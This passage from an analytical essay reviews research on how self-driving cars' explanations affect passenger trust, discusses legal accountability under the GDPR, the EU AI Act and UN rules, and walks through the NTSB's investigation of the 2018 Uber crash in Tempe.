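| Feeling of wanting to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
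| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety was significantly higher on the drive with frequent errors than on the drives with rare errors or vague messages. The wish to take over was significantly higher with frequent errors than with vague messages (*p* = 0.017), but did not differ significantly between frequent and rare errors (*p* = 0.61).

Felt safety after the vague drive did not differ significantly from felt safety after either of the other drives, so the results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations led people to feel less safe. One participant said vagueness could even help, because words such as "vehicle" and "road user" were correct and so made the car seem to understand its surroundings better.

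Whether the vague messages succeeded depends on their purpose. They did well at reassuring people, who felt about as safe as with nearly perfect specific messages, and whose wish to take over was the lowest of the three conditions. But if a car misidentified half of the road users around it, vague messages could hide this from a passenger deciding whether to rely on the car. They would fail if their purpose was to support that decision.

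The experiment cannot show how large this danger is. Omeiza and colleagues did not define the number of hidden errors in the vague condition. One table lists it as zero, but the text says there might have been some. A direct test would give one group vague messages and another group specific messages about the same faulty perception system, then let both groups decide when to take over.

There is also a reasonable argument for hiding some mistakes. A car that mistakes a van for a bus may still drive around it well, and a passenger who seizes the wheel because she sees the mistake would be relying on the car too little. A vague message misleads her only if the errors it hides make bad driving more likely. The errors in this experiment did not, because the researchers designed them to have no effect on the car's movements.

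### How people respond to wrong explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied errors on a larger scale. They showed 232 people simulated driving videos of 10 to 30 seconds online. Each person saw nine scenarios drawn at random from a larger set, each in three versions with identical driving. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the messages were:

- accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"
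- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road"
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road"

Kaufman and colleagues found these averages after excluding three scenarios in which the car had not driven perfectly. All are out of 10 except the choice to rely on the car.

| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
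| Chose the car over driving themselves | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were significant (*p* < 0.001). The wrong reason alone cut satisfaction by about half and lowered confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points. Mistakes about the action lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points when acting on them would have caused a crash.

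Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that errors in the car's messages made people doubt its driving, which was the same in every version. This doubt may be sensible if the messages and the steering depend on the same perception system, because a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may also misjudge how that person will move. Errors reveal much less about the driving if a separate program writes the messages, but participants had little basis for telling which kind of car they were watching.

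Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators that reassure passengers about the driving even when an explanation is wrong. They acknowledge that these indicators could mislead people if the driving and explanation systems share components.

The experiment did not include a version without explanations, so it cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Seeing the same scene three times may also have drawn participants' attention to the wording. Afterwards, they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their choices than the car's driving ability, as one would expect when only the explanations had changed.

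All these errors were also visible to people watching the video. Kaufman and colleagues' participants would probably have accepted explanation A, "A truck hid the crossing", as accurate, because its error is not visible to a viewer.

Other evidence suggests that people often miss mistakes they cannot easily check. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to believe an AI system even when its explanations were wrong. Passengers may therefore penalise a car for calling a pedestrian a cyclist, which they can see is wrong, but reward it for a false explanation of its own decision.

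### Why average trust can mislead

A hypothetical experiment shows how trust can rise without becoming better calibrated. Passengers take equal numbers of correct and faulty drives and rate their trust from 0 to 10 during each. Some hear nothing, some hear "The car is driving carefully" on every drive, and some hear what the car has detected and is responding to.

| Message | Trust on correct drives | Trust on faulty drives | Average trust | Difference |
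|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| "The car is driving carefully" | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| What the car is responding to | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The reassuring message raises trust by two points on both good and bad drives, so average trust rises from 5 to 7, but passengers distinguish good driving from bad no better than before. The informative message leaves average trust unchanged but doubles the difference in trust between good and bad drives. Researchers who reported only the average would recommend the reassuring message and conclude that the informative one had no effect.

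The consequences depend on how passengers act on their trust. Suppose they stop the car whenever their trust falls below 5. Without a message, they stop only the faulty drives. The reassuring message raises their trust on faulty drives above that threshold, so they stop none. Their decisions are worse, even though the difference in trust between correct and faulty drives is the same.

None of these experiments provides results for the column on faulty drives. Kaufman and colleagues showed only accurate and lawful driving, Omeiza and colleagues kept perception errors from affecting the car's movements, and Koo and colleagues' automatic brake responded to real hazards. Du and colleagues told participants beforehand that the car could drive safely on its own. Their finding that advance explanations raised trust is therefore compatible with either message in the invented experiment.

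Researchers can include faulty drives in a simulator. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ayoub and colleagues in which drivers faced takeover situations with systems of different quality. The drivers quickly adjusted their trust when a car clearly showed its limits. Researchers could add different explanations to this design and record when people take control. They would need many faulty drives to get a reliable result, far more than a passenger would encounter on the road, which might make participants unusually watchful.

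### What short simulated rides can show

A controlled experiment can show whether a message changes people's responses under the conditions tested. Kaufman and colleagues kept the driving identical and changed only the words, so the words very probably caused the lower ratings. Their experiment is much weaker evidence that 36.5% of people would choose to rely on a real car, because participants were answering a question about a video and risked nothing.

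People in a simulator know they will not be hurt. In Du and colleagues' experiment, anxiety averaged only 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, which left little room for an explanation to reduce it. Du and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect partly to the car's high level of automation, since their participants had no driving to do. Many simulators also lack motion. Koo and colleagues played a braking sound and made the pedal push back because their participants could not feel the car slow down. A passenger in the braking case would feel a jolt, and might want a different explanation from someone who only saw the car brake on a screen.

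Short exposure is a more serious limitation for trust. Over months of riding, a passenger might stop listening to the messages, find that the car doesn't behave as they led her to expect, or become so used to good driving that she stops watching the road. A drive of four or eight minutes cannot show which of these will happen. The samples are also narrow. Koo and colleagues recruited students aged 18 to 27, and the average age in Kaufman and colleagues' study was 23.6.

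### Comfort as a goal in its own right

Despite these limits, passengers' feelings are still worth measuring. A passenger in a driverless taxi may have no steering wheel or brake, so takeover performance is irrelevant to her, but anxiety makes her ride worse even if the car is safe. People who refuse to ride in a safe car because its behaviour frightens them also lose any benefits it offers. Passengers know best whether they feel anxious, so a questionnaire is a sensible way to measure this.

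Raising trust can also improve calibration. If people refuse to rely on a car that drives better than most humans, they trust it too little. A truthful message that reassures them would make their judgement more accurate. But researchers need evidence about the car's reliability before they can call higher trust an improvement.

Comfort is a good reason to choose the timing and wording of a true explanation carefully, but not to prefer a false one. Even a passenger without controls may decide whether to ride again, let a child ride alone, or watch the road, and each decision depends on what she believes the car can do.

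### The four explanations inside the car

If the purpose is reassurance, C ("To be able to stop if someone stepped out") is probably the best of the four. A and B ("The car ahead showed brake lights") probably come next, because they are short reasons of the kind that drivers in Koo and colleagues' study accepted, and a passenger can confirm that both describe the street. D ("Without the truck it would have kept its speed") is probably last, because she has to imagine a different street when she wants to know about this one. None of the experiments compared these sentences, so this order is a prediction.

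If the purpose is to support correct reliance, B is the best of the four. A, C and D would lead the passenger to expect the car to slow at the next hidden crossing, and if she had a stop button, she might wait too long to press it.

B may still not help her enough, because it doesn't mention hidden crossings and she may assume that the car slows for those as well. A warning such as "This car does not slow for crossings it cannot see" would help her more. The warning describes a limit of the car, not why it braked, so a study that tested only explanations of single events would not include it. It would probably also lower her trust, which is appropriate given that limit.

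## Explanations for investigators, regulators and courts

Passengers usually stop needing an explanation when the ride ends, but if the car hurts somebody, investigators, insurers and courts want to know what happened and who is responsible. An explanation has to lead them to the right answer, but it doesn't have to be short or reassuring, because they can take months to study a few seconds of driving.

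### Being called to account

In *'Accountability'*, Mulgan says the core meaning of the word is being called to account for one's actions. People have since stretched it to cover things like officials' internal standards of behaviour. Mulgan notes that critics can object that this makes outside scrutiny seem less important. A company that studies its own cars' logs may learn a lot, but it isn't accountable in the core sense until somebody outside can demand answers.

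Omeiza and colleagues take from Mulgan the idea that accountability is an exchange. One side asks for answers and for things to be put right, and the other responds and accepts responsibility if necessary. They expect the car to provide the answers as an explanation. But a car can't pay compensation or correct its own design, so a person or company has to accept responsibility.

### Three questions about a decision

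*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines when US law requires people to explain their decisions. It identifies three conditions: the decision must have affected someone else, there must be some use in knowing whether it was wrong, and there must be a reason to suspect a mistake. One of its examples of a suspicious decision is a self-driving car suddenly veering off an empty road.

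In their view, an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the decision. This principle leads to the three questions that Zablocki and colleagues later adopted. For each question, the table gives a legal use and the answer in the braking case.

| Question | A legal use | Answer in the braking case |
|---|---|---|
| What were the main factors? | Checking that a custody decision took the child's interests into account | The brake lights, but not the truck |
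| Would changing one factor have changed the decision? | Checking how a college used race in admissions | Yes for the brake lights, no for the truck |
| Why did similar cases get different decisions, or different cases the same one? | Checking that a bank treats similar borrowers consistently | The car slows at one hidden crossing and not at another because only the first has a braking car in front of it |

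Doshi-Velez and colleagues also propose checking whether an explanation works as a simple rule that predicts the system's decision, both for the recorded input and for slightly altered versions of it. "It slows for brake lights" correctly predicts all three of the engineers' runs, while "It slows when a truck hides a crossing" predicts only the first. Regulators could use this test to require correct explanations in a certain share of cases, or only in certain situations.

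This check needs only inputs and outputs, so a company can answer the questions without revealing how its software works. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider that enough for most legal purposes. But the check can't distinguish the two versions of the cautious car, because they slow in exactly the same situations. An investigator can find out whether the car checked the hidden crossing on the day only from a record from inside the planner. Such questions require what Kuznietsov and colleagues call traceability.

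A justification instead shows that an action was good or lawful. "Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance" could justify the braking even if the car had braked for some other reason. The three questions also cover only the decision to brake. If a driver behind ran into the car, a court would need to know whether gentler braking would have prevented the collision, which also depends on that driver.

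Some legal claims don't depend on the reasons for a decision. Under strict liability, defendants who caused an injury must pay for it even if they did nothing wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite US product liability, under which someone injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer chose the design. A claim over an autonomous car would still need evidence that its design caused the injury, so investigators would still have to explain the crash.

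### Records have to exist before the question

A doctor can often explain a diagnosis years later from memory, but a computer system can explain a past decision only if its designers chose in advance to store the inputs, intermediate steps and outputs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that these records, unlike a person's memory, can be exact.

The designers also have to anticipate which terms people will ask about. A camera supplies pixel values, and engineers need labelled examples to train a system that converts them into terms such as "pedestrian". Lawyers often settle which terms matter only after an accident. If the car in the braking case had no category for a hidden crossing, its log could not show whether it had detected one. Engineers might be able to train a program to find hidden crossings in the stored images, but finding one would not show whether the car had detected it.

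When records are missing, courts can already draw conclusions against the side that could have supplied the information, or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping.

### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the usual source for claims about a "right to explanation". Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, which Article 22 describes as decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit assessment, that a person subject to such a decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court added that it could be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, which would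 answer a question close to the second one in the table.

Researchers disagree about how far the GDPR requires explanations from self-driving cars. Doshi-Velez and colleagues read the final GDPR as requiring explanations only in very limited contexts. Omeiza and colleagues argue that self-driving cars should not be exempt, because they can reveal where passengers go, by which routes and when. That is a good reason to apply data protection law to the location records, but a weaker reason to demand an explanation of the braking, since the car didn't use the passenger's data to decide when to brake. A pedestrian whom the car filmed and then hit would have a better argument, but she would have to persuade a court that a steering or braking command is a decision about her.

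Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation of decisions based on listed high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and credit. Cars fall under a separate system called type approval, in which an authority approves a model before the manufacturer can sell it. Article 2 exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from most of the Act's provisions, including the transparency duties, so a driver or victim can't use Article 86 to ask why a car braked. The Act does require the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

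UN vehicle rules deal more directly with driving and concentrate on records. Regulation 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, requires a car to log events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, and starting an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator could learn from this log that an emergency manoeuvre began, but not what the car was reacting to.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum added identical rules to two international agreements, with support from the US, China, the EU, Japan and Britain. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the effective date only about a month after the vote, but the official's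 date is probably more reliable because he was secretary of the working party that proposed the rules.

The new rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). A correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images compulsory for the seven seconds before and the seven seconds after a triggering event. In the braking case, such images would show the truck and the brake lights, but not which of them the car responded to. To find that out, someone would still have to rerun the policy or examine other records.

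Manufacturers must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. Even a convincing safety case justifies only the system as a whole. It doesn't explain why a car braked in a particular instance, just as a low accident rate can't establish who was to blame for a particular accident.

The draft also required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). To apply that wording, someone has to decide what counts as a cause. If a driver following too closely hits the braking car, the collision would not have happened without the sharp braking. The braking was therefore a cause on Woodward's account, although many people would blame only the driver behind. Under the test WAM describes, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, which raises the more practical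 question of what such a driver would have done.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes accountability clearer by requiring each authorised vehicle to have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives. The Act sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, and whose role does not include establishing blame. Ministers can require companies to collect and share information, but a duty to share information is different from a duty to explain it.

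### How investigators explained a fatal crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a detailed timeline from the software's log. These are some of the entries:

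| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but it held back emergency braking |
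| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After that second, it could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, and by then hard braking could no longer prevent it.

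If the car had displayed "Keeping speed because the bicycle is staying in the next lane" 2.5 seconds before impact, the explanation would have accurately described the software's reasoning but missed the woman crossing the road. An observer describing the video would have left out the software's mistake. Investigators need to know both what the software concluded and what was happening on the road, because the mismatch between them is the fault they are looking for.

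The log could not answer every question, so the NTSB combined it with other evidence:

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What was the operator doing? | Camera inside the car, tablet log, streaming records | Looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| Could she have seen the woman in time? | Night-time test at the site, analysis of the line of sight | Yes, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding |
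| Would Volvo's own emergency braking have helped? | Simulation by Volvo | It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the rest |
| Would changed software have helped? | Simulation by Uber, with a version from six months later | It would have braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact |

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. That was plausible, since using the tablet was part of her job, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it. Investigators could likewise treat a car's reasoning trace as testimony to check against other records.

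The video was also misleading by itself. It showed the woman only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night could see much better than the recording showed. If they had relied on the video, they might have concluded that even an attentive operator had almost no chance of avoiding the crash.

The last two rows of the table cover what would have happened otherwise. Their evidence is weaker because each company simulated its own product. Volvo's simulation also assumed perfect sensors.

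Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving to avoid possible interference between the two systems' radars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection. Track tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research support Volvo's result. A standard car of the same model either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Another team could accept every entry in the log and still name Uber's software or management as the main cause. People can agree on the causal history and still emphasise different parts of it, as in Lewis's example of the icy road and the bald tyre.

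The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Its account establishes a great deal about what happened, but a court deciding who should pay would need to hear the evidence itself.

### Testing explanations on investigators

If an explanation is supposed to help people establish what happened, researchers should test whether it does. They could build a fault into a driving policy, record an accident in simulation and give the records to several independent teams. They could then measure how many teams found the right cause, how long the teams took and how often the teams agreed with each other.

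The Tempe investigation can't supply these measurements. It had no comparison team working with different records, and investigators also spent part of the 20 months between the crash and the report studying Uber's management and state regulation. Zemni and colleagues' experiment with counterfactual images comes closer because they planted a fault for participants to find, but the participants were not reconstructing an accident.

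Researchers would have to report all three measurements together. Suppose ten teams investigate the braking case with only the video and explanation A ("A truck hid the crossing"), and ten others receive the video, the software's log and permission to rerun the policy. These results are invented:

| Material | Teams that named the brake lights | Pairs of teams that agreed | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
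| Video and explanation A | 1 of 10 | 80% | 2 hours |
| Video, log and reruns | 7 of 10 | 47% | 9 hours |

In the first group, the other nine teams all blamed the truck, so 36 of the 45 possible pairs agreed. In the second, the three teams that were wrong each chose a different cause, so 21 pairs agreed. Explanation A made the teams faster and more likely to agree, but nearly all of them were wrong.

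Evaluations should also score agreement separately on what happened, what caused it and who is responsible. If two teams disagree about whether the car detected the truck, the problem lies in the evidence. If they disagree only about whether Uber or its operator was more responsible, a better log may not resolve the disagreement.

Teams should also be able to answer that they can't tell from the records. A team given only the inputs and outputs of a cautious car could not tell whether its planner had checked the hidden crossing, so "We can't tell" would be the correct answer. A study that forced the team to choose would reward guessing.
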